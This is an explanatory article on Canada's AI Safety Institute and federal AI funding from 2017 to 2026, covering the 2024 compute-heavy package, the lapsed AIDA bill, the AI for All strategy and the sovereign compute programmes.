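# The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the 2024 federal funding for AI safety and compute

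## Canadian AI policy before the 2024 budget

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is a federal body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, funds outside research on them and has a mandate to test AI models. The Canadian government announced $50 million for it in April 2024, as part of a $2.4 billion AI package that was mostly for computing power. (Sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) The institute opened that November. It is separate from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has the same initials.

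CAISI is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that oversees industrial and research policy. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* that, at the launch, ISED planned to fund academic work through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that already ran the national programme for AI talent. The National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal laboratory organization, was to work on problems of direct interest to government, such as cybersecurity. All three organizations had worked on AI for years, and the institute inherited their working practices and contracts.

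For funding of this kind, the federal government announces a sum in a budget, a department commits it by signing an agreement with a recipient, and the recipient spends it, sometimes years later.

### The national AI strategy

Canada's first AI policy was meant to stop researchers from leaving. In March 2013, Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old company that University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two graduate students, and other American firms began hiring professors and students from Canadian laboratories. According to The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy*, university administrators and company executives then lobbied the federal government for help. In its March 2017 budget, the government announced $125 million for CIFAR to run a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the first national AI strategy in the world.

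The money paid for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, multi-year awards that draw researchers to Canada or keep them there. It also paid for research and training at Toronto's Vector Institute, Montréal's Mila and Edmonton's Amii, which are known as the national AI institutes. By June 2022 the institutes had trained more than 1,500 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows, according to the Government of Canada (2022).

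The 2021 budget renewed the strategy with $443.8 million over ten years and widened it beyond research to include business. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets out who was to receive the money and when.

| Recipient | Announced in Budget 2021 | Fiscal years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | $208 million | 2021–22 to 2030–31 | $160 million for academic talent and research centres at the institutes; $48 million for CIFAR's other research and training programmes |
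| Global Innovation Clusters (five industry consortia) | $125 million | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | Commercial AI projects, many by small firms |
| Amii, Mila and Vector | $60 million, up to $20 million each | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | Helping businesses turn research into products |
| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | $40 million | 2022–23 to 2026–27 | Computing capacity for AI researchers |
| Standards Council of Canada | $8.6 million | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | AI standards and a scheme for certifying conformity |

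These amounts add up to $441.6 million, about $2 million less than the published total. ISED committed the money mainly through contribution agreements, federal contracts that pay an outside organization for stated purposes and require it to report back. The department therefore sets the terms, while CIFAR and the institutes run the programmes.

The table has no line for safety research, but some took place anyway. People interviewed for ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) said that the chairs' five-year funding was flexible enough for a researcher to turn quickly to a new subject, and gave AI safety as their example. The *Evaluation* also cites a fall in Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers, from 10% in 2019, when it ranked second to the United States, to 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth. The number of researchers in Canada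 grew over those years, but the number in other countries grew faster.

### Why researchers and firms said they lacked compute

Compute means the chips, data centres and cloud services used to train and run AI models. A model learns from data during training, and the finished model produces answers during inference. Both phases need specialized chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers either own or rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

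The $40 million for compute was 9% of the 2021 renewal, and buying the machines was slow. The Digital Research Alliance, a non-profit that runs the country's public research computers, had planned to choose its new AI systems by spring 2023. ISED's auditors found that the choice slipped by a year and three quarters, past the April 2024 budget. They blamed most of the delay on procurement, which required consulting many parties when little equipment was on the market. Agreeing on how to share the GPUs also took time, because the three institutes wanted quick access while the Alliance and ISED had to consider researchers across the country. Those involved had come to see the project as a stop-gap.

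In 2022, researchers applied for almost five times as much GPU time as the Alliance could provide (Hemmadi, 2024, *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute*). This is probably the best single piece of evidence for a shortage, because it is based on requests rather than opinions. It may still overstate the need, since the Alliance doesn't charge researchers and applicants who expect to receive less than they request have reason to ask for more.

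Politicians and journalists picked up a comparison of national computing power from the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University. In *Can Canada Compute?*, Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen (2024) added up the performance of each country's large supercomputers as of November 2023, measured in petaflops (one petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second). Canada had 41, the lowest figure in the G7. The United Kingdom, next lowest, had 82, and the United States had 3,726. Per person, the United Kingdom had about a fifth more than Canada, and the United States had more than ten times as much.

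Shared Services Canada, the federal government's IT agency, owned machines that provided half of Canada's 41 petaflops. Universities had about 18, and only three of their five systems had hardware suited to AI. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen estimated that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would take about 100 days on all the Canadian machines together and about six months on the university systems alone, compared with less than four days on Frontier, a single American research supercomputer. The 41-petaflop count excludes the commercial cloud data centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already ran in Canada, so it is a better measure of the computing power available to researchers than to firms.

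Cost was the main problem firms had with compute. ISED ran a consultation between June and September 2024, after the government had announced the funding, and received more than 1,000 submissions. ISED's *What We Heard Report* (2024) states that 45% of the AI firms and developers that answered the online survey named high cost as a barrier. Researchers most often complained about availability (43%), while 25% cited cost. Start-ups said they were locked in to one cloud provider and paid a premium for short contracts. Researchers described queues and machines with only a few GPUs per node, which suit older kinds of scientific computing better than training large models. Respondents chose to take part and many stood to gain from a subsidy, so the percentages indicate what people complained about but don't reliably measure how many were short of compute.

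Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen found federal tax credits, wage subsidies and loans for companies adopting technology in general, but no federal programme that paid directly for compute. They wanted the government to act quickly, but were less enthusiastic about self-sufficiency than many participants in the later debate. They thought full Canadian control of compute might be unachievable even in the long run, and might not be worth the cost.

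### How AI safety institutes began

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that studies the risks of advanced AI and, in some countries, tests models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the earliest institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan. All three are technical organizations within government that work on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy at large, and none has regulatory powers.

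Their main activity is model evaluation, the structured testing of a model's abilities, failures or safeguards. Testers give a model tasks in an area of concern, such as breaking into computer systems or helping with a biological weapon, and record what it manages to do. They may also try to get around the developer's safeguards.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute follows a British model. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with about £100 million, to bring expertise on the most capable AI systems into government. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments at the summit signed a declaration that singled out the most capable general-purpose models as a source of risk, through deliberate misuse or loss of control,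 and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The US announced its own institute at the same time, and Japan followed in February 2024.

Canada's interest dates from the same meeting. Five months before the budget, François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, told Hemmadi at Bletchley that his office was looking into both a safety institute and more domestic compute, the two halves of the 2024 package. Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal computer scientist who helped found modern deep learning, quickly backed the idea of an institute.

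Institutes without legal powers depend on developers' goodwill. Eight companies agreed at Bletchley to let the UK institute examine their models before release, but Hemmadi reported a year later that the institute had struggled to get access. The US institute reached an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic only in August 2024. Araujo and colleagues reported a concern that such closeness to industry could compromise an institute's impartiality, and complaints that the institutes duplicate the work of existing standards bodies and pay too little attention to bias and fairness.

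Governments began to link their AI safety institutes at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when ten countries, including Canada, and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories expressed a shared ambition to build a network and listed possible activities, such as exchanging evaluations and information about models' risks, but they did not commit to any budget or test. Canada had by then announced funding but had not set up its institute. In October, Araujo and colleagues wrote that the Canadian institute looked similar to the first wave of institutes and that the government had published no news of it.

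CAISI opened on 12 November 2024, nine days before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) held its first meeting in San Francisco. The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya was a founding member without having signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed there but were not founding members. The members agreed to work on research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting test results, and bringing in countries at all levels of development.

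In December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its membership stayed the same. The network released its first joint guidance for outside evaluators around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. CAISI wrote an accompanying piece on how much evaluators should disclose.

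### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

If an institute can only make requests, another body needs the power to compel compliance. The Canadian government drafted a law for that purpose, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), well before it considered creating an institute. It introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. ISED's *Bill C-27 summary* explains that the bill also included a proposed consumer privacy act and a proposed act to set up a privacy tribunal.

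AIDA would have required private organizations responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to identify, assess and reduce the risk of harm to people's health, safety and security. The minister and a new AI and Data Commissioner would have enforced it. Mondaq's *Primer on AI regulation in Canada* lists the sanctions: administrative fines, prosecution for regulatory offences, and separate criminal offences for the most serious conduct. Federal departments would have been exempt.

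The draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) did not specify which systems counted as high-impact. *The AIDA companion document* (2023), by the Canadian law firm BLG, noted that the government had left this and other core concepts to later regulations, so a company reading the bill could not tell whether it applied to its products. Another firm, McInnes Cooper (2025), recalled that the inclusion of an AI law in a privacy bill had caused surprise, and that critics had complained of no significant consultation beforehand.

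Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) records that the House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to the industry committee, which held 34 meetings on it over the following year and a half. Clause-by-clause review was due to start on 8 April 2024. The day before, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the AI package in Montréal, with $50 million for the safety institute and a separate $5.1 million for the commissioner's office. McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024* places the $5.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year, which shows that the government expected to have a law to enforce by then.

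The committee last met to consider the bill on 26 September 2024. In November it extended its pause until at least February, with a long list of amendments still to consider. According to a timeline on Mondaq, one of the main disputes was over the privacy tribunal and had little to do with AI. On 6 January 2025 the Governor General prorogued Parliament at Trudeau's request, which ended the session and killed every unfinished bill. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025) noted that the government had given no sign of bringing these bills back quickly.

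CAISI opened while AIDA was stuck in committee. Eight weeks later, it lost the prospect of a regulator that could have issued orders based on its findings. The remaining federal measure was a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI from September 2023, whose signatories promise to assess the possible harms of their products.

The government has since taken a different route, releasing a new AI strategy, an online safety bill and a privacy bill within two weeks in June 2026 (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). The online safety bill, C-34, would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly and require them to have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). Its target is narrower than AIDA's high-impact systems. A proposed Canadian Digital Safety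 Commission would enforce the bill and oversee private-sector privacy, with binding orders and penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue (BetaKit, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, 2026).

The old objection has also returned, with Geist (2026) criticizing the government in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* for leaving dozens of important questions in C-34 to future regulations. In early December 2026 the bill was still before the Commons heritage committee, and MediaPolicy.ca (2026) expected changes to it in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*.

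## How the 2024 package divided $2.4 billion

Prime Minister Trudeau announced the AI package on 7 April 2024, nine days before the government tabled the budget that contained it. The announcement lists six funding items, which total $2,405.1 million. All amounts in this table are as announced.

| Purpose | Announced | Share of the package |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: an AI Compute Access Fund and a Canadian AI Sovereign Compute Strategy | $2,000 million | 83.2% |
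| Regional development agencies, for AI start-ups and for AI adoption in fields such as farming and health care | $200 million | 8.3% |
| The NRC's AI Assist Program, for smaller businesses that build or deploy AI | $100 million | 4.2% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | 2.1% |
| Sectoral Workforce Solutions Program, to retrain workers whose jobs AI may disrupt | $50 million | 2.1% |
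| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner, the planned regulator | $5.1 million | 0.2% |

The government announced 40 times as much for compute as for CAISI. Some official summaries omit the regulator's funding. ISED's paper for its 2024 compute consultation, for example, lists only the other five items, which total exactly $2.4 billion. McCarthy Tétrault noted that the budget also included $3.5 million over two years, outside the package, for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international initiative. Together, the funding for CAISI, the regulator and the partnership provides $58.6 million for safety, enforcement and international governance, equal to 2.4% of the package's total.

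The compute, regional and AI Assist money covered five years, and the worker training money covered four. The Logic (2024) reported that the finance department had scheduled $1.6 billion for compute and for AI development and adoption in the last two years, 2027–28 and 2028–29. If those categories match the three five-year lines, which total $2.3 billion, about 70% of that money fell in the last two years, compared with 40% under an even split. Firms and researchers complained of a shortage in 2024, but most of the money was at least three years away when Trudeau announced it, and a later government could still reschedule or cancel it.

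### Whether federal money shifted toward safety and compute

McCarthy Tétrault described the $2 billion as a shift from the 2021 budget, which had only $40 million for compute. Comparing all three rounds of federal AI funding makes this claim easier to judge.

| Purpose | 2017 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research talent and training, through CIFAR | $125 million (100%) | $208 million (47%) | none |
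| Business adoption and commercialization | none | $185 million (42%) | $300 million (12%) |
| Compute | none | $40 million (9%) | $2,000 million (83%) |
| Standards and regulation | none | $8.6 million (2%) | $5.1 million (0.2%) |
| AI safety institute | none | none | $50 million (2%) |
| Worker training | none | none | $50 million (2%) |
| Published total | $125 million | $443.8 million | $2,405.1 million |

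Federal AI funding already included money for compute in 2021. The 2024 package shifted the funding toward compute, making the amount 50 times larger and raising its share from under a tenth to more than four-fifths.

That claim is harder to defend for safety. The institute gave safety research its own organization and budget. This was a new purpose, since neither earlier round had a line for safety research, although some Canada CIFAR AI Chairs already worked on it. But the institute's share of the package was small, and the 2021 round had included a related item, money for AI standards and certification. If that item counts as spending to make AI safer or more accountable, such spending rose only from 1.9% of the 2021 round to 2.3% of the 2024 package, where it covered the institute and the regulator.

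The government did not take the money from older programmes. CIFAR's 2021 funding runs until 2030–31, and the 2024 package is in addition to it. Across the three rounds combined, compute accounts for 69% of the announced money, CIFAR for 11% and CAISI for less than 2%.

The comparison leaves out ordinary research grants and business subsidies, some of which may have paid for safety work. According to the 2024 announcement, the three federal granting agencies had awarded $936.8 million for AI-related research since 2017–18, and the NRC's assistance programme for industrial research had given $705.8 million to AI firms. The government put its total investment in AI and digital research since 2017 at over $2 billion, about as much as the 2024 package allocated to compute alone.

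### The government's reasons and the early objections

The government's case was mainly economic. *Economic Growth and Productivity* (Government of Canada, 2024), a budget page, lists the package among measures to raise productivity. In his announcement, Trudeau began with well-paid jobs, then argued that other countries had started to spend heavily on computing infrastructure and that Canada had to do the same to keep its position. On this argument, more compute would attract investment and help recruit researchers.

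ISED's consultation paper called compute "one of the missing pieces" and said that small firms struggled to afford it when competing with larger buyers. It cited €7 billion for a European supercomputing programme and £900 million for British machines as evidence of the competition Canada faced. The announcement's shorter case for CAISI was that the institute would help Canada understand and protect against the risks of advanced or "nefarious" AI systems, including risks to specific communities.

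The announcement's economic case credited Canada with 10% of the world's top-tier AI researchers, an outdated figure from before its share fell to 3%. The government presented Canada's lead in talent as the advantage that compute would build on, but that lead had already shrunk. This doesn't refute the case for compute, since a shortage of machines may be one reason researchers leave. However, the package contained no new money for research positions, so it relied mainly on compute to keep them in Canada.

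Chips and data centres are expensive, while a research institute mostly pays for people and grants, so the 40 to 1 ratio of compute to safety funding doesn't by itself show that the government cared little about safety. But cost seems to be only part of the explanation, because the UK's £900 million for compute was only about nine times what it had announced for the taskforce behind its AI Safety Institute. The European Union also planned to spend a smaller share on compute than Canada. McCarthy Tétrault put the EU's planned AI investment until 2027 at $10 billion, including $3 billion for compute. The gap between that 30% and Canada's 83% exaggerates the difference, because the EU figure covers a whole programme, while the Canadian package added to existing research funding.

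The early criticism that McCarthy Tétrault recorded was about the same budget's proposal to raise the taxable share of businesses' capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, from one-half to about two-thirds. Critics feared that this would discourage private investment in the start-ups that the AI package was meant to help. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen's doubts about self-sufficiency are more relevant to how the package divided the money. Buying machines would send some of the money abroad in any case. In February 2024, the government had signed a letter of intent with Nvidia, the American chip designer, and McCarthy Tétrault took this as a hint that Nvidia would supply some of the hardware.

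### The 2026 strategy, AI for All

Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, launched a national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The new commitments that ISED priced in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) total $2.36 billion, nearly the same as the 2024 package. Riehl (2026) rounded the total down in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) gave $2.86 billion because it included LIFT, a $500 million financing programme from the federal Business Development Bank of Canada. The same article gave a total of $6.6 billion when it included money the government had already announced.

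The next table leaves out LIFT. All sums are again announced.

| Purpose | 2024 package | AI for All |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $2,000 million | $700 million |
| Regional development agencies | $200 million | $500 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | $50 million |
| NRC's AI Assist Program | $100 million | no new sum |
| Sectoral Workforce Solutions Program | $50 million | no new sum |
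| AI and Data Commissioner | $5.1 million | no new sum |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund, for investment in AI companies | none | $500 million |
| Health projects and health data | none | $400 million |
| Commercialization at the national AI institutes | none | $130 million |
| Support for creators, and digital skills for schoolchildren | none | $80 million |

The regional agencies received two and a half times their 2024 amount, and CAISI received the same amount as in 2024. All $700 million for compute goes to the AI Compute Access Fund, which subsidizes smaller companies' computing costs and started with $300 million. The government said it would also continue to deliver the $2 billion from 2024.

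AI for All doesn't mention the other three funding lines, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were cut. The 2024 money for AI Assist covers five years and hasn't run out. For workers, the government turned to different programmes, promising up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements for young people, half of them through existing student and summer work schemes. The commissioner's office was the line most clearly dropped, because the bill that would have created it had died.

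Compute receives 30% of the new money in AI for All, down from 83% in the 2024 package. CAISI receives 2.1%, the same share as in 2024. Compute funding fell from 40 times CAISI's funding to 14 times only because compute's share shrank. Most of the share that compute lost went to helping companies adopt AI, investing in Canadian firms, and health care.

This fits the strategy's stated priorities. The Prime Minister presented three principles: trust, opportunity and sovereignty. The main numerical targets are economic. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from about 12%, and expects up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031. It treats safety as a condition for adoption, reasoning that people won't use systems they consider dangerous. The strategy therefore lists CAISI's funding under trust, along with plans for privacy and online safety laws, labels for AI-generated content and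 a certification scheme for AI products.

Several of the larger promises have no dollar figure, including a public supercomputer, renewed funding for AI standards and an increase in the number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs from 130 to nearly 200. The shares above are therefore only a rough guide to the government's priorities. The missing figure for the chairs may explain why *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports more than $200 million for CAISI and the three national AI institutes, when the amounts listed for them total $180 million.

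### Later budgets

Parliament still has to approve the money a strategy announces. The November 2025 budget, seven months before AI for All, already included $925.6 million for public AI infrastructure under Canadian control, according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025). That amount can't simply be added to the $2 billion, because a government can announce existing money again under a new name.

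The government tabled the next budget, Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), on 5 November 2026. Champagne, the former innovation minister, was now finance minister. BNN Bloomberg's *CanCon, espionage and Trudeau's archives* (2026) reported that the budget proposed $142.1 billion in new spending. The budget's main AI measures were again about compute and adoption.

The government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity in Canada, which had about 300 megawatts of AI data centres at the time. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) reports that developers need large, reliable customers before they can borrow to build a data centre, and prefer established foreign firms to young Canadian ones. The government proposed to use backstops, which are guarantees against a loss, and offtake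 agreements, which are promises to buy future output. It appeared ready to group small companies and guarantee payment for the compute they had agreed to buy, but the details were still unsettled. Such a guarantee costs the government money mainly when a buyer fails to pay, so its size in megawatts is a poor guide to its eventual cost.

The budget also included $1 billion to adopt AI in federal departments and services, according to *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026). That is 20 times the new money for CAISI. The government planned a tax incentive modelled on American relief for people who hold shares in small companies, a move in the opposite direction from its 2024 proposal on capital gains.

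The 2026 budget included some money for safety in a broad sense. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026) mentions funding for digital regulation and AI governance. The budget chapter on security, Finance Canada's *A safe and sovereign Canada* (2026), begins by listing the safe and responsible use of AI among the government's aims, but its opening list of new measures covers defence, online safety and disaster preparedness, and doesn't include CAISI. The institute's second $50 million is best counted as announced rather than committed.

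The compute top-up is further along. On 26 November 2026, the government reopened the AI Compute Access Fund to applicants in health and life sciences, with $1 billion available in total. By then the government had committed $118 million to 89 companies, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026).

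## What happened to the $2 billion for compute

On 5 December 2024, eight months after Trudeau announced the money, Champagne launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. The strategy divides the $2 billion among commercial data centres, public computing infrastructure and a subsidy for smaller firms. The subsidy was meant to address the high costs that firms reported in ISED's consultation, and the public infrastructure was meant to address the shortages that researchers described.

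"Sovereign compute" means compute in Canada and under Canadian control and law, but in practice ISED has set a different test for each programme. The Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) gives the amounts announced that year, all of which are maximums.

| Programme | Announced in 2024 | Who may apply | Federal share of the cost |
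|---|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge, for commercial data centres | up to $700 million | Companies, industry consortia, and partnerships between industry and universities | No fixed rate in the call |
| Public infrastructure, mainly a supercomputer | up to $1 billion | For the supercomputer: non-profits, colleges and universities, alone or at the head of a consortium | No fixed rate in the call; up to about $890 million in total |
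| AI Compute Access Fund | up to $300 million | For-profit firms with fewer than 500 employees | At first up to 67% or 50%; since November 2026 up to 80% or 50% |

The government has announced up to $240 million for the AI company Cohere and about $118 million for 89 smaller firms. Together these awards come to 18% of the $2 billion. The supercomputer, the largest item, appears to have had no host as of early December 2026.

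### Commercial data centres and Cohere

The government hopes the AI Compute Challenge will draw private money into Canadian data centres. ISED's *AI Compute Challenge* gives preference to complete data centres that are ready for commercial use, though makers of chips, servers and networking equipment may also apply. ISED accepts applications at any time and gives priority to projects that can start immediately. It expects applicants to bring in private investment and significant provincial or territorial support. In return for federal money, it wants data centres to offer Canadian firms a substantial amount of capacity at competitive rates.

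The Challenge's sovereignty test is mostly about location. Sensitive data must stay in Canada, in data centres subject to Canadian regulation, but the call doesn't require a Canadian owner.

That allowed the arrangement behind the strategy's first award. On 6 December 2024, the day after the launch, the government announced up to $240 million for Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments. Cohere was to spend the money on capacity in a new Canadian data centre, in partnership with CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Cohere therefore got the use of computers in Canada, while much of the subsidy would pass through it to CoreWeave. The award equals about a third of the Challenge's budget.

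Federal support for Cohere has since grown beyond compute. Stan (2026) reports in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* that the government backed the company's $7 billion funding round in October 2026. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, links to her own report that put the federal investment at up to $1.6 billion, more than six times the 2024 award. This was an investment in the company, so it shouldn't count toward the $2 billion for compute. It fits AI for All, in which ISED argued that Canada should take equity stakes in its best technology companies, as France, Japan and the United States do.

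### The public supercomputer

ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides the $1 billion for public infrastructure into three parts. Most is for a new supercomputer, funded through the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP). Shared Services Canada and the NRC are to set up a smaller, secure facility where government and industry can do research, including for national security. Because both will take years, ISED also set aside up to $200 million to expand existing systems, such as those of the NRC, the national AI institutes and the Digital Research Alliance.

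In June 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) put the supercomputer's share at up to $705 million. When it invited applications on 15 April 2026, the ceiling was about $890 million over seven fiscal years, starting in 2026–27. The 2025 budget accounts for at least part of the increase. Its $925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, which Unpublished and other outlets reported as a new plan, included $800 million that the government had already set aside, so only $125.6 million was new. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) attributes the machine's funding to both the 2024 and 2025 budgets.

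ISED's *Program guide* for the supercomputer splits the work between two organizations. One will design, build and run the machine, and the other will give researchers accounts, allocate their computing time, train them and answer their questions. The April call was only for the first organization, and applications closed on 1 June 2026. Companies may join a consortium, but a non-profit, college or university must lead it and sign the contribution agreement.

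ISED assigns 60% of an application's score to technical execution and 40% to the programme's priorities, such as speed, sovereignty and economic benefits. But several criteria count towards both parts of the score, including the building schedule, proof that suppliers will deliver the GPUs, and Canadian control over data. An applicant that already has a site, electricity and a supply contract therefore has a larger advantage than it would if each criterion counted only once.

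The sovereignty test is much stricter than the one for commercial data centres:

- Canadian organizations must own the core computing and storage equipment or control it by contract, with safeguards against a foreign party cutting off access on its own.
- Canadian institutions must decide who uses the machine and for what.
- The host must give priority to keeping data in Canada.
- The host needs enough technical expertise, and enough rights to inspect suppliers' code, to judge changes to the software for itself.

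ISED accepts foreign hardware and leased machines, but asks the host to use Canadian firms for installation and support where possible. The supercomputer would be sovereign in the sense that Canadians would decide how to run it, but they would still depend on foreign manufacturers to repair and replace it.

Researchers are the main intended users, but the host must also give companies a share of the computing time. It may charge them for private work and put the revenue into maintenance and new hardware. ISED wants separate environments for open academic research, industrial projects and sensitive data such as health records.

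ISED aims to provide a significant level of service within about 18 months of the government signing an agreement. If the government signs in January 2027, the first service would start around the middle of 2028, more than four years after Trudeau's announcement, and full capacity would come later. AI for All promises a "world-leading" supercomputer by 2031, which leaves time for a long delay or a second stage of construction.

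The government has announced the $890 million but has not yet committed it. ISED warned applicants that the call did not oblige it to fund anyone, and that any agreement depended on spending authority from Parliament and approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending. It also acknowledged that the price of advanced GPUs had risen sharply. Because the grant is capped, further increases would leave researchers with a smaller machine.

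Canada may gain some access to foreign supercomputers in the meantime. In October 2026 the government said it would join the European supercomputing programme (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Two years earlier, ISED had cited European spending on supercomputers as a reason for Canada to build its own.

### The subsidy for smaller firms

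The AI Compute Access Fund pays part of a company's cloud computing bill. ISED's *Program Guide* (2025) sets out the rules for the first call, which closed on 31 July 2025. Applicants had to be for-profit companies with fewer than 500 full-time employees and a research team in Canada. They also needed either revenue or a Series A investment, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. Unincorporated Indigenous-owned businesses could also apply, but they too had to operate for profit.

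Firms could apply if they had between $100,000 and $5 million in compute costs for training a model, adapting an existing one or running a finished product for customers. The fund covered two-thirds of the cost of Canadian compute and, until the end of March 2027, half the cost of foreign compute. ISED reimburses firms after they have paid their suppliers, so it may spend the money long after committing it. Some awards are effectively grants, but firms whose projects offer weaker benefits to Canada may have to repay the money.

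ISED hoped to make decisions within 60 to 90 business days of the deadline, or by about early December 2025. The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, announced the first awards on 12 May 2026, which gave $66 million to 44 projects, including $16.8 million to eight in British Columbia (Government of Canada, 2026). Another 45 firms received a total of $52 million in November. The average award so far is about $1.3 million.

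The recipients are mostly companies that apply AI to a particular industry. BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund* mentions SenseNet, which detects wildfires, and Spare, which plans public transit routes. The Logic also names three venture-backed companies, Basetwo, EarthDaily and Vendasta. BetaKit reported that the November recipients include Solink, a surveillance technology company, and myStoria, a virtual health care service.

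Solomon called the fund oversubscribed, but after both rounds ISED had committed only 39% of the original $300 million. Slow assessment explains at least some of the gap, because the government said in May that it was still finalizing decisions and would make more offers. The delay also makes the subsidy worth less, because under the original rules firms can normally claim only costs incurred after signing, and projects must end by 31 March 2028. A firm that signed in November 2026 would have about 16 months of subsidized compute, compared with more than two years if it had signed within ISED's planned period.

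#### The new definition of a sovereign provider

In the first call, compute again counted as Canadian based on its location. An American cloud company with a Canadian subsidiary qualified for the two-thirds rate as long as its machines and the customer's data stayed in Canada. ISED changed this when it reopened the fund in November 2026. To get the new rate of up to 80%, a firm must buy from a provider that is incorporated in Canada, has Canadian owners and operators, makes its decisions in Canada, and processes and stores its data there. Firms that buy from a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary can get only up to 50%, McIntyre reported.

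The difference is large enough to change where firms buy. A firm previously paid about $333,000 of a $1 million bill with either kind of provider. It now pays $200,000 with a Canadian-owned provider and $500,000 with a foreign company's subsidiary. Within the fund's limits, a Canadian-owned provider could charge two and a half times as much as a foreign-owned one before its customers would save money by switching.

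Solomon said the aim was to create demand that would support investment in Canadian infrastructure. The price advantage may create that demand, but it also weakens the pressure on Canadian-owned providers to keep their prices down. Some of the subsidy meant for AI start-ups could go to the companies that sell them compute.

### AI for All and the promise of 850 megawatts

AI for All adds $700 million to the Access Fund and promises the supercomputer, but its largest plans rely on private investors. The government wants data centres that can each grow to at least 100 megawatts and serve a wide range of Canadian clients. It intends to attract investment partly by bringing its own and Canadian industry's computing work to these centres. In June 2026, ISED said it was finalizing partnerships whose members had proposed 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030, and eventually up to 2.3 gigawatts, with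 investments in the tens of billions of dollars.

Megawatts measure electrical power, not computing speed, so 850 megawatts would provide more computing with newer chips, but the figure still gives a sense of scale. AI for All cites an estimate that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030, of which the proposed 850 megawatts would meet about 15%. ISED expects large foreign cloud companies to supply much of the rest, and says Canada will continue to welcome them where they bring clear benefits.

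The day before the first Access Fund awards, the federal government said it was working with Telus, a Canadian telecommunications company, on a private project for three large data centres in Vancouver and Kamloops, British Columbia, BetaKit reported. Bell, another Canadian telecommunications company, plans a 1.2-gigawatt centre in Saskatchewan, which would have four times the roughly 300 megawatts the whole country had in 2026.

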